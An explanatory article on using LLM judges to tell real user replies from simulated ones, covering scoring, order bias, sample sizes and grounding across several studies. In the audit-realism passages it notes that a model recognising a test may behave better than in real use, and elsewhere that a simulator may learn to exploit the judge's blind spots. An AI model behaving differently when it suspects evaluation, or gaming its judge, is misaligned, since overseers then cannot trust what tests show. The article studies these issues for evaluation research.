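# Using a language model to judge which replies are human and which are generated

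## What the test is and what its score can mean

In a real-versus-generated test, a language model either reads one reply and judges whether a person or another model wrote it, or reads one of each and picks the human one. Whoever runs the test knows the answer and can mark each verdict right or wrong. Researchers use such tests mainly to find out how realistic simulated users are. These are models that play the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant.

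*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes one full example. A user asked a chatbot where rain comes from, and the chatbot explained how droplets form in clouds and offered to say more about the water cycle. The user's real next message was "is it safe to drink the rain". A model in training to imitate this user wrote "What is the water cycle?" A second, much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, read three earlier conversations by the same user, the exchange about rain, and the two candidate replies in random order. It rated which reply the user had written on a scale from 1 (certainly the real one) to 7 (certainly the generated one), with 4 meaning no idea. It gave a 3, a slight lean towards the right answer.

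In its explanation of the rating, the model gave the generated question full marks for following from the conversation but ruled against it on style, claiming that this user "consistently types in lowercase" and often leaves out question marks. In fact, five of the user's seven earlier messages in the prompt begin with a capital letter, and six end with a question mark. The verdict was correct but the main reason for it was false, so even a correct verdict can be weaker evidence about the replies than it seems.

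The larger model here is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to evaluate a text, in this case to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The generator is the model whose replies are being judged. A generator that plays the human side of a conversation with an assistant is called a user simulator. Not every generator does this. For example, Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Reddit comments.

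### Why researchers run it

Studies with real users are expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine language models, either to get help with a mathematics problem or to write a document. A tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and nine cents with the paper's profile-based simulator. Human studies are also hard to repeat, because the pool of participants changes from one round to the next. But a model simply told to play the student does not write like one. Its messages in the tutoring task averaged 88 words, while real students averaged between 15 and 16. Before relying on simulated users, Dou and colleagues therefore showed an LLM judge two conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked it which was which.

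Some tests need a simulated user even when real conversations exist. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) wanted to replay recorded sessions between developers and coding agents (programs that write and change software on request), replacing the old agent with newer ones. The developer's original messages soon stop fitting the new session. For example, a complaint that the agent saved its changes too early makes no sense if the new agent has not saved anything. The simulated developer therefore has to write new messages, and someone has to check that they still resemble real use. As a partial check, 16 developers read replies from simulated versions of themselves and marked 49% as sounding like them, 38% as partly so and 13% as not like them.

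The judge's verdicts can also be used to train the generator. Wang and colleagues reward their simulator when the judge finds its reply hard to tell from the user's own. Earlier methods rewarded closeness to the one reply the user actually sent, which penalised other replies the same person might reasonably have given. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator trained on verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots instead of learning human habits.

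### What the test does not measure

People often write worse than models do, so a reply can score poorly on quality and still be judged human. Wang and colleagues had a separate judge score how closely each reply engaged with the conversation and fitted the user's known behaviour. In the chat data, their trained simulator and the untrained Qwen3.5-397B both scored higher than the real users' replies, so this score should not be read as a measure of realism.

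A close match in style also doesn't necessarily make a simulated user hard to tell from a person. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated users both for style and for how well a judge could tell their conversations from human ones. Claude Opus 5 did well on writing style, scoring 3.92 out of 5, but the judge's accuracy on its conversations was 42.3 percentage points away from the 50% expected from guessing, where the maximum distance is 50. The simulator that Phan and colleagues trained scored lower for style but was harder to tell from a person.

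The test also differs from the AI-text detection that teachers and editors do. A teacher with one essay of unknown origin does not know which model might have written it or how many students use one, and may never learn the truth. In a real-versus-generated test, the researcher chooses the generator, decides how many texts of each kind to include, and knows the source of every one. The researcher therefore uses the judge's verdicts to try to learn about the generator, not to find out where a text came from. A judge that works well for this purpose could still be useless on an essay of unknown origin.

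### From Turing's game to a machine that judges

The test comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and has to say which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. This compares the interrogator's error rates with and without the machine, whereas later tests usually compare the judge's accuracy with 50%. A poor interrogator would do badly in both games, so Turing's comparison includes a rough check on the judge.

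In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), the cognitive scientist Stuart Watt argued that the Turing test depends on the judge's "naive psychology", the everyday faculty with which people understand and predict one another, and that this faculty biases the judge when deciding whether something has a mind. Watt's inverted test makes a machine the judge in order to study how such decisions are made.

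A machine judge passes Watt's test if it shows "the same regularities and anomalies in the ascription of mental states" as a person, as quoted in *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025). This means it must make the same mistakes as people, rather than be right as often as possible. It must fail to tell a human from any machine that gets past human observers, and it must detect any machine that they catch.

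Suppose a simulator fools every human reader but never uses the same word twice in a message. A judge that meets Watt's condition will miss this, while a judge built for maximum accuracy will detect it and so fail Watt's standard. Which judge a researcher should use depends on the claim at stake. For the claim that people cannot tell simulated users from real ones, a judge with human weaknesses is a cheap substitute for a panel of people. If the simulated users are used to test an assistant, the more accurate judge seems better, since the assistant might respond to a regularity that no person would notice.

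Watt's condition also poses a practical problem because people's verdicts differ. In a study by Rathi and colleagues, volunteers read transcripts of other people's Turing tests and agreed with the original interrogator's verdict only 68% of the time. The researchers doubt that matching any particular person's verdicts is a meaningful standard for a machine.

Rathi and colleagues' study with volunteers is an example of a displaced test, in which the judge only reads a finished conversation. Such a judge cannot follow up a suspicious answer and must rely on the original interrogator's questions. Interrogators were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, a small gap that could be due to chance. Most LLM judges differ from the original interrogators in two ways, since they are machines and they only read the conversation. When Rathi and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, it did worse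 than either group of people.

### Two explanations for a wrong verdict

In the doctoral thesis *Seeing things as people*, Watt (1998) warned that without an understanding of how people ascribe minds, it can become impossible to separate the psychology of the observer from that of the observed. The same problem arises in a simpler form when an LLM judge gets an answer wrong. The tester knows who wrote each text, so the errors are easy to count but harder to explain. When a judge takes a generated reply for a human one, the reply may have been convincing, or the judge may have been bad at the task.

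The table gives the accuracy to expect when the judge sees one human and one generated text and has to pick the human one.

| | Realistic generator | Unrealistic generator |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong judge** | Near 50%: there is little to find | Well above 50% |
| **Weak judge** | Near 50%: there is little to find, and the judge would miss it anyway | Near 50%: the differences are there and the judge misses them |

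Accuracy near chance can mean that the texts don't differ, that the judge can't detect a difference, or both. A judge that guessed at random would pass every simulator as human. High accuracy is more informative because it requires both a real difference between the texts and a judge that can detect it, but that difference could be deep or as trivial as a missing capital letter.

Accuracy well below 50% means that the judge has picked up some difference between human and generated replies but attached the wrong label to it. This happened to the human readers in the study by Rathi and colleagues when they judged a version of GPT-4o instructed to write informally and make spelling mistakes. They called it human 84% of the time, more often than they called actual people human. The same readers recognised ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine 88% of the time. Because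 the same judges can do well on one machine and badly on another, the words "strong" and "weak" in the table only apply to a particular kind of text.

To choose between the three cells, a tester needs separate evidence about the judge. *TRACER* (2026) provides some of the best, for human judges. Annotators saw a user profile and two dialogues, one from a real user and one from a simulator, and had to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time against general-purpose language models, 61.8% against a simulator that had only learned to copy example dialogues, and 49.5% against the fully trained version. A convincing generator is a much more likely explanation for the last figure than poor annotators, since they did so well against the general-purpose models. Some doubt remains, because the general-purpose models were recognizable by their tidiness and lack of human imperfection,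 and training may have removed that clue while leaving others that nobody had thought to look for.

LLM judges need the same kind of record, and testers can establish one beforehand. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, a 2026 study of simulators that slip into the assistant's manner, hid the last message of real conversations and had GPT-5 reconstruct it. GPT-5 Mini, the judge, then scored the real and reconstructed messages from 1 to 5 for how user-like they were in brevity, informality and the pace at which they gave out information. Over 998 pairs, the real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The judge is clearly sensitive to the difference, at least when GPT-5 is the generator and the difference is one of style.

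Other judges have lower baseline accuracy. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tested ten sets of worked examples in the prompt of a small judge model, which picked the real conversation 71% of the time with the best set. If a new simulator brought that judge down to 50%, its accuracy would fall by 21 points. The accuracy of the annotators in *TRACER* fell by more than 48. Both end at chance, but the *TRACER* result is much stronger evidence about the simulator.

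*SWE-Together* (2026) is harder to interpret. Its simulated developers send a real developer's recorded messages when the right conditions arise. Four annotators compared real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Because the interval includes 50%, the researchers concluded that people generally could not tell the two apart. But the interval is also consistent with annotators being right as much as 59% of the time, and the result on its own fits any of the three cells.

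Kim and colleagues later reported a result that gives reason to doubt the judges. They ran the same simulator design on a different set of tasks, with coding agents told either to repeat or to avoid the actions the real developer had objected to. Another language model labelled the simulator's errors. In 96.1% of the replays, the simulated developer at least once let the agent carry on where the real one had stepped in. The settings differ too much for this to overturn the earlier result, but it suggests how annotators could miss a large difference in behaviour. A developer who types "continue" looks human, and only someone who knows what the real developer did at that point can see that the reply is wrong.

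## Setting up the comparison and computing the score

Before running a real-versus-generated test, a tester has to decide whether the judge reads one text or two, whether each text is a single reply or a whole conversation, and what form the judge's answer takes. These choices can change the score as much as switching generators does.

### One text or two

The simplest test gives the judge one text and asks whether a person or a model wrote it. The tester then calculates a pass rate for the human texts and another for the generated texts, each being the share that the judge calls human. Both are necessary because some judges give one verdict much more often than the other, and a judge that calls most texts human would give almost any simulator a high pass rate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models that accept audio labelled spoken dialogues one at a time. They were right 45% of the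 time on average, compared with 73% for people, and several of them called most of the dialogues human.

A paired test avoids this problem. The judge is told that exactly one of the two texts is human, so it has to choose even if it would label both human when shown them separately. Pairs can also be easier to judge correctly. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) collected 557 pairs of dialogues from an earlier Turing test, with one dialogue in each pair involving a person and the other a machine. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, labelled 77.38% of the individual dialogues correctly. Choosing the dialogue in each pair with the higher GPTZero probability of being human gave the right answer 89.41% of the time.

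A detector needs a cut-off to label single texts, but not to pick the human text from a pair. Suppose it gives a human text a 40% probability of being human and a generated text 10%. With a cut-off of 50%, it labels both as generated and gets the human text wrong. If it only has to pick the human text from the pair, it chooses correctly because 40% is higher than 10%. Accuracy on single texts is therefore not comparable with accuracy on pairs, even for the same detector and the same texts.

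Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, preferred comparing pairs for another reason. They study automated audits, in which one model (the auditor) invents a situation and plays both the user and the computer environment, to see how a second model (the target) behaves. A target that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. The researchers first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), but the ratings bunched around a few values, and the judge confidently rated some real coding sessions as tests. They then had the judge compare each audit transcript with a series of real ones, and the share of comparisons in which it picked the audit transcript as the real one varied more smoothly. They call this share the realism win rate, and it works like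 the win rate in a test of human and generated replies.

The result of a paired comparison depends partly on which real text the tester chooses. Kissane and colleagues checked for this by pairing real transcripts with each other. If the judge had responded only to whether a transcript was real, every kind of transcript would have won about half its comparisons. But Sonnet 4.5 ranked harmful requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, as the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions as the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this pattern. A simulated conversation on a harmful subject is therefore at a disadvantage when paired with a real coding session, however well the simulator writes. Dou and colleagues reduce this problem by pairing real and simulated conversations about the same mathematics problem or document.

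Kissane and colleagues also tried hiding one audit transcript among many real ones, but gave this up because the prompts became very long and the judge could find the odd one out without knowing what a test looks like. The judge's output mentioned, for example, that the audit transcript was much longer than the WildChat conversations around it.

Length can also be a clue when the judge compares replies in pairs. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor 235 turns instead of the usual 30. The transcripts they selected from these audits were three to five times as long as normal ones. For two of the three target models, even the most realistic of these transcripts did no better than normal ones, and the researchers think length could be the reason.

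### One reply or a whole conversation

When the judge compares single replies, both replies follow the same messages, so any difference the judge finds is in the replies themselves. But in actual use, a simulator also has to continue from its own earlier messages, which a comparison of single replies doesn't test.

Kim and colleagues ran both versions with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. For single turns, they took 569 real replies from 89 recorded coding sessions and had each simulator write a reply at the same points. For whole sessions, they compared the recording with a replay in which a simulated developer worked with a new coding agent. The table gives the Turing distance, the number of percentage points between the judge's accuracy and 50%. A lower value means the judge was worse at telling real developers from simulated ones.

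| Simulated developer | Single turns | Whole sessions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only with the developer's goals | 42.2 | 44.4 | +2.2 |
| SWE-Interact | 26.0 | 28.7 | +2.7 |
| SWE-Together | 26.3 | 47.8 | +21.5 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 19.7 | 24.7 | +5.0 |
| SWE-WhatIf without its profile of the developer's style | 19.3 | 24.7 | +5.4 |

SWE-Together is level with SWE-Interact on single turns but comes last on whole sessions. It relies on the real developer's recorded messages, which fit the recorded conversation but soon stop fitting a replay. The simulated developer then mostly tells the agent to carry on.

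The coding agent also changes in the replays, so the judge may have relied on the agent's messages as well as the developer's. This is unlikely to explain the whole jump, because the distance for SWE-WhatIf rose by only 5 points under the same conditions.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that giving an auditor a tool for writing realistic user prompts raised the realism win rate for the first user message but not for entire transcripts.

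More text doesn't always help the judge. When Hager and colleagues grouped their dialogues by length, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 59% to 86% and didn't rise steadily with length. They caution that the groups with the longest dialogues were small and that the mix of machines differed between groups.

### A choice, a scale or a rating

A forced choice gives the simplest score, but it counts a guess as much as a confident verdict. The 1–7 scale that Wang and colleagues use, where 4 means no idea, also records how confident the judge is. This is useful in training because a generator can get partial credit for a reply that almost convinces the judge.

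An accuracy calculated from these scores depends on how the tester treats the 4s. To compare their judge with people, who had to choose, Wang and colleagues counted scores below 4 as picking the real reply and scores above 4 as picking the generated one, and left out the 4s. Suppose a judge scores 30 of 100 pairs below 4, 10 above 4 and 60 at exactly 4. Its accuracy is 75% (30 of 40 pairs) if the 4s are left out, but 60% if each 4 counts as half right. The average score has a different weakness, because a mean of 4 can come from a judge that scores every pair 4 or from one that always gives an extreme score and is wrong half the time.

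The score also depends on how "undecided" verdicts are counted. In a Turing test in Finnish described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), human judges gave 178 verdicts during their conversations, of which 66 were correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided. Counting the undecided verdicts as errors gives 37% correct, which looks far worse than chance, while excluding them gives 49%. The researchers subtract the incorrect verdicts from the correct ones and divide by all 178, which gives −0.02, where 0 is the level of guessing.

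Rating each text separately from 0 to 10 can show that both texts look generated, or that neither does, which a forced choice can't. It also requires fewer judgments. With 100 real and 100 generated texts, it takes 200 ratings, while comparing every real text with every generated one takes 10,000 comparisons. But the tester has to trust that a 6 in one prompt means the same as a 6 in another, and Kissane and colleagues found that ratings bunched together, which gives some reason to doubt it. They recommend using several measures together.

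### The SimulatorArena protocol

The procedure that Dou and colleagues designed for *SimulatorArena* is a paired, forced-choice test of whole conversations. Kim and colleagues later adopted it. It works as follows:

1. The tester takes a real conversation and has the simulator hold one about the same task.
2. GPT-4o, the judge, reads both conversations. The prompt explains that one user is human and the other simulated, and asks the judge to concentrate on the users' messages.
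3. The judge analyses each conversation, compares them, names the one with the human user and gives its confidence from 0 to 100.
4. The tester swaps the order of the conversations and asks again.
5. If the judge picks the same conversation both times, that is the verdict. If it picks the same position both times, and so a different conversation each time, the answer with the higher confidence counts.

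For example, suppose the real conversation comes first and the judge picks the first one with a confidence of 80. After the swap, it again picks the first one, which is now the simulated conversation, with a confidence of 65. The answer with a confidence of 80 counts, so the pair is marked correct.

The swap is meant to counter position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer a text because of its place in the prompt. The tie-break gives every pair a definite result unless the two confidences are equal. However, the final score then doesn't show how often the judge merely followed the position, so the tester would have to report that separately.

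If p is the percentage of pairs in which the judge identifies the real user, the score is |p − 50|, the Turing distance, which runs from 0 to 50. Dou and colleagues got distances between 5.1 and 40.6 for their simulators, on 427 tutoring conversations and 459 about writing a document. One of the largest improvements came from giving the document-writing simulator a target range for message length, which cut its distance from 38.0 to 10.6. Much of what the judge had noticed was therefore probably length, or something that changes with it.

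### What the missing sign hides

Dou and colleagues drop the sign of the gap between accuracy and 50%, because accuracy far below 50% is also evidence that human and generated replies differ.

The distance from 50% doesn't show whether the judge's accuracy was above or below it, and that matters for interpreting the result. A distance of 38.7 points could mean an accuracy of 88.7%, where the judge usually identifies the simulator, or 11.3%, where it usually mistakes the simulator for the person. In the first case, the simulator probably writes like a machine. In the second, it may be overdoing the signs of a human writer, such as slang and typing errors, and adding more of them would make the simulator worse.

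In tests by Hager and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 was right on 60.14% of 557 pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 39.86% of the same pairs. Both have a Turing distance of 10.14, although Claude Opus 4.1 did better than chance and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse.

The missing sign also makes changes in the distance hard to interpret. In the tutoring task, Dou and colleagues found that describing the real user's writing style to the simulator raised its distance from 12.8 to 22.6. From the distances alone, this could mean that the judge's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 72.6% because the description made the simulated student easier to detect. It could also mean that accuracy fell from 62.8% to 27.4% because the judge now usually mistook the simulated student for the real one.

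Another problem is that chance errors inflate the distance. In an ordinary accuracy, these errors cancel out over many tests because some are too high and others too low, but a distance can't fall below zero. If a judge guesses on 100 pairs, its accuracy will be 50% on average, but its average distance from 50% will be about 4 points. Reporting p itself avoids both problems, and readers can still work out the distance from it.

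### How order changes the realism win rate

The realism win rate is directional, with 0% meaning that the judge always recognises the artificial transcript and 50% meaning that it does no better than chance. Kissane and colleagues used it to test whether audits become more convincing when the auditor can draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code. With these resources, the average rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

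In 2026, Menon examined how much such numbers depend on how the tester presents the transcripts. The study used 10 synthetic transcripts, five for each of two scenarios, and 10 real ones from WildChat that a language model had selected for similar complexity and subject matter. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each compared every synthetic transcript with every real one, three times in each order, for a total of 5 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 300 comparisons per scenario.

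Both judges rated a synthetic transcript as more realistic when it came second. Moving it from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, depending on the scenario, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Sonnet wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but described the same text as "a genuine research implementation" when it came second. Sonnet's order effect is larger than the 28-point improvement that Kissane and colleagues measured, so a tester who always puts the generated text in the same place could mistake the order effect for realism.

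Averaging over the two orders removes any advantage a transcript gets from being shown first or second. The balanced win rates were between 4.4% and 7% with Opus 4.5 as the judge, and between 28% and 45% with Sonnet 4.5. Menon also had the same judges rate each transcript by itself three times, on a scale from 0 to 10. Every real transcript had an average rating at least as high as every synthetic one, so the synthetic transcripts' win rate would be 0% if the higher-rated transcript always won.

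The judges could separate the two groups perfectly when they read one transcript at a time, but made mistakes when they read two together. The reverse happened with GPTZero, probably because it never read two dialogues at once. It scored each one separately, and the researchers compared the scores. A tester can do the same with an LLM judge, so that the order of the texts has no influence.

Whether separate ratings are good enough for this seems to depend on the material. Menon's real transcripts were all technical conversations, while the ones Kissane and colleagues used also included harmful requests and users in unusual situations. The prompts were also worded differently. In an audit, it matters whether a model notices the test without being asked, and Menon leaves open whether pairs or single ratings better reflect this. Menon's study used only 20 transcripts and two judges from one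 company, so the exact percentages may not hold for other judges. The order effect is better supported, because the judges read the same pairs in both orders.

The choice of judge also affects the win rate. Ahlqvist and colleagues use a copy of the target model as the judge, because they want to know whether that model could recognise the audit. With the standard auditing method, the win rate was 10% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both target and judge, and 1% when GPT-5.5 was both. GPT-5.5 may simply be the better judge, so the difference doesn't show that the audits of Sonnet were more realistic.

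### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. The generated text wins 40 times when it comes second and 4 times when it comes first. A tester who used only one order would report a win rate of 40% or 4%. Averaging over both orders gives (40 + 4) / 200 = 22%.

That figure is fairer to the generator, but it doesn't describe how the judge behaved. Suppose the 4 pairs that the generated text won when shown first are among the 40 that it won when shown second. Then the judge chose the generated text in both orders in 4 pairs, the human text in both orders in 60, and whichever text came second in the other 36. Those 36 pairs contribute 18 of the 22 percentage points.

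The SimulatorArena tie-break would settle the same 36 pairs by confidence. The generated text would win only 4% of all pairs if the judge were always more confident when it was right, and 40% if it were always more confident when it was wrong. The Turing distance could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 46 with the same choices by the judge, so it helps to report the three groups of pairs alongside the score.

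Each pair of texts appears twice, so the 200 verdicts are also not independent. For example, if a judge ignored order and picked the generated text 22% of the time, its second run would only repeat the first. The correct 95% confidence interval, based on 100 pairs, would be about ±8 points, but a tester who counted 200 observations would report ±6. The tester can instead score each pair as 0, ½ or 1 and calculate the interval from those 100 scores.

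Reusing the same texts causes a similar problem. Menon's 300 comparisons per scenario involve only five synthetic transcripts. More repetitions would measure the judge's inconsistency more precisely, but they wouldn't show how the judge would do on a sixth transcript. The same problem arises with human judges. Wang and colleagues collected 600 votes for each simulator on each dataset, with six people voting on each of 100 cases. If those votes were independent, the interval would be ±4 points. The reported intervals range from ±4.5 to ±6.1 points, and the widest is equivalent to having about 260 independent votes.

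### Why 50% does not prove that the texts are indistinguishable

An accuracy of 50% can have several causes besides a weak judge. For example, if the tester puts the human text second in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the second text will score exactly 50%, even if the generated texts are absurd.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. The human judges in the data of Hager and colleagues were right 54.58% of the time overall, which looks close to guessing. But they were right 68.53% of the time against machines without a persona prompt (instructions to write as a particular kind of person), and only 39.85% of the time against machines with one. In a sense, they could tell both groups from people, but they usually gave the wrong answer for the second. A tester who reports results separately for each generator and each type of conversation is more likely to notice this.

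A result near 50% may also depend on who the judges are. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), people chose among a real person's reply and several simulated ones. Five strangers picked one simulator's replies significantly more often than the real ones. Seven acquaintances of the person picked the real replies most often, because the simulator had learned to write like a human but had not learned this person's style.

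### How many pairs a test needs

Even with a good judge, a small test leaves a wide range of possible accuracies. For n independent pairs and a true accuracy p, written as a fraction, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side of the result. It is widest at p = 0.5. For an interval of ±5 percentage points, the tester sets this expression equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

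n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a result of 50% is ±9.8 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pairs, so narrowing it to ±2.5 points takes more than 1,500.

Some published differences are too small to interpret. On single turns, SWE-WhatIf had a distance of 19.7 with its style profile and 19.3 without it. Even if all 569 replies were independent, each figure would have an interval of nearly ±4 points. For whole sessions, the interval is roughly ±9 points because there are only 89 recordings, so the 4-point lead of SWE-WhatIf over SWE-Interact could also be due to chance. The simulators worked on the same sessions, so comparing them session by session might show whether the lead is real without new data.

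The smallest distance that Dou and colleagues report, 5.1 points on the 427 tutoring conversations, is just outside the ±4.7 expected from guessing if the pairs were independent. But only 66 people took part, and conversations by the same person resemble each other, so the true interval is probably wider and the judge may have been guessing.

Showing that a judge can't tell the texts apart takes more data than showing that it can. The tester first has to choose an acceptable range of accuracy, such as 45% to 55%, and the entire confidence interval then has to fall inside it. With 384 pairs, this happens only if the measured accuracy is almost exactly 50%. If the true accuracy is 50%, the tester needs about 1,050 independent pairs for an 80% chance of success.

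## Grounding the judge: what it should be shown

The message "is it safe to drink the rain", with no capital letter or question mark, looks human on its own. To judge whether a particular user wrote it, the judge needs to see how that user normally types and what came before, and it can only get this from its prompt. Grounding means giving the judge evidence about the particular person and situation, so that it can try to decide whether this person wrote this reply at this point. Without that evidence, it can only decide whether the reply sounds human.

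### Six kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence changes the question that the judge can answer.

| What the judge reads besides the text | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | Would a person write this here? |
| The person's earlier messages | Did this person write this? |
| A summary of the person | Does this fit the description? |
| The real reply, labelled as real | How close is this to what the person wrote? |
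| Sample texts from both sources | Which group does this text resemble? |
| Explicit criteria | Does this text have the listed features? |

The conversation so far shows whether a reply makes sense, but it can also affect how the judge sees the reply. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes a test with role-playing chatbots. The researchers wrote a good and a poor version of a character's earlier messages, had models continue from each, and then showed the judge every continuation after both versions. The stronger continuations scored 0.49 points higher on average. But showing continuations after the better history lowered their scores by 0.16 points, because a weak continuation stood out more after good writing. The judge was rating quality, but a similar contrast could affect a verdict on authorship.

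A summary of the person is shorter than their messages, but a judge that sees only the summary can't check it. Wang and colleagues had a small model turn each user's history into notes on values, verbal habits, style, usual length and background. If the notes on the user who asked about rain had wrongly included "types in lowercase", a judge without the messages could not have found the mistake. They gave these notes only to the generator, whose human-likeness scores hardly changed whether it had the history, the notes or both. That result is little evidence of what a judge needs.

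Labelling the real reply gives away the answer, so the judge can only measure similarity. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), the judge reads a real and a simulated conversation, both labelled, and scores how well the simulated user reproduces the real one's behaviour. The judge is told to ignore differences in subject matter and to allow for differences in how the assistant behaved. This helps find where a simulator goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether the judge could have told the two users apart without the labels.

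Explicit criteria make a judge more consistent in what it assesses. The judge in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, which scored messages for brevity, informality and the pace of information, preferred the synthetic message to the real one in only 12% of pairs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings. But these criteria describe users in general, and a generator can exaggerate the traits they reward. Adjusting a small model's internal activity to make it write more like a user raised its average score from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. In tutoring conversations, the same method exaggerated the behaviour in the users' profiles by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with the real users. A judge given only the general criteria can't detect this, because it has no information about how the individual user behaves.

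Criteria can also describe the machine instead of the person. One of the prompts in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) includes a written guide to detecting AI text. Such a guide can only cover the AI habits its writers already know about, so it may miss new ones as generators change.

### A prompt about one person in one conversation

The judge prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote combines several of these kinds of evidence. For each user in the chat data, they set aside two to four conversations as the history and draw the test cases from the others, so the history never contains the reply at issue. The judge reads this history, the current conversation and the two candidate replies. It then scores each reply from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

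- **Immediate target:** what the reply responds to, and whether it speaks from the user's side of the conversation.
- **Human goal:** what the user would be trying to do, such as joke, object or ask something new, and whether that is plausible for this user.
- **Communication style:** whether wording, punctuation, roughness and length match the user's earlier messages.

The judge also gives each reply four penalties from 0 to 1, for copying, speaking as the wrong person, attacking a claim that nobody made, and sounding like an assistant. The total is:

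score = target + goal + style − 3 × (average of the four penalties)

A negative total counts as 0. The difference between the two totals determines the rating from 1 to 7, and a difference of less than 0.25 gives a 4, "cannot tell".

In the rain example, the real question scored 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.8 and the generated one scored 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0, with no penalties. The difference of 0.8 gave the rating of 3. Without the style scores, the totals would have been 1.8 and 1.7, and the rating would have been 4. The correct verdict therefore depended on the style scores, even though the judge had misdescribed the style of the user's messages.

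The formula also limits the effect of a single fault. Suppose two replies are equal on the three criteria, but one has such obvious chatbot formatting that it gets the full penalty of 1.0. That reply loses only 0.75 points, so the rating moves one step from "cannot tell".

LLM judges have trouble using evidence about a person in related tasks too. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether five LLM judges could tell when an assistant's response appropriately used what a user had said in earlier conversations. The judges were unreliable even with the full history, and making the relevant evidence easier to find helped only a little. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges had the same material as the users of a research tool, plus six worked examples. Their predictions of whether those users would be satisfied were no better than always giving the most common answer.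 Neither study tested whether judges could identify who wrote a text, but both required them to apply evidence about a particular person.

A tester can use a program to count some features instead of relying on the judge's reading. Kim and colleagues use ordinary code to measure how often a developer starts messages with a capital letter, how the messages end and how long they usually are. The code turns the results into fixed sentences, such as "None of their messages say please or thanks." Kim and colleagues give this profile to the simulator, but a tester could also give it to the judge or use it to check the judge's stated reasons.

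### Human reference data and calibration in MirrorBench

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of evidence on the same material. It took 795 real conversations from four public collections and had five language models play the users. ChatbotArena and OASST1 contain general conversations with assistants, while ClariQ and QULAC contain exchanges where a search system asks the user to clarify a request.

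For each conversation, another model first summarises the user's intent, behaviour, tone and persona. The simulator receives this summary and talks to GPT-4o, which plays the assistant. GPT-4o has the real conversation in its prompt and tries to keep the new one on the same path. The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet in the main experiments, then evaluates the simulated user in three ways:

1. It reads the real and the simulated conversation, labelled as such, and scores their similarity in style and tone from 0 to 1.
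2. It reads the same two conversations without labels and picks the one with the more human user, or declares a tie. It does this three times, with the order chosen at random.
3. It reads only the simulated conversation and uses a three-line rubric to decide whether the user seems real.

The results depend heavily on which model is the judge, whatever evidence it is shown. On ChatbotArena, with GPT-4o as the simulator, the similarity score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 across four judges, and the rubric score from about 0.79 to 0.98. In the unlabelled comparison, some judges picked the simulated user more than half the time, while others did not. A score of 0.8 therefore means little on its own, but the same judge can still be used to compare two simulators.

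Hathidara and colleagues also measure how varied the real users' vocabulary is in each collection, and report how many standard deviations each simulator is from the human average. On QULAC, all five simulators had a less varied vocabulary than people, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which the judge had rated the most human on every collection. The vocabulary measure uses the whole set of human conversations, while the judge reads one case at a time and could miss a narrow range of words that only shows up across many cases.

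To calibrate the judge, they also have it compare each real conversation with itself and each simulated conversation with itself. For the unlabelled comparison, they rescale the simulator's win rate like this:

calibrated score = (win rate − simulated baseline) / (human baseline − simulated baseline)

The formula's result is cut off at 0 and 1. Both baselines should be close to 0.5, since a judge has no reason to prefer one of two identical conversations, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. For example, with a simulated baseline of 0.50 and a human baseline of 0.51, a win rate of 0.49 becomes 0 and a win rate of 0.52 becomes 1. A difference that could easily be due to chance moves the score from 0 to 1, so the raw win rate seems more informative.

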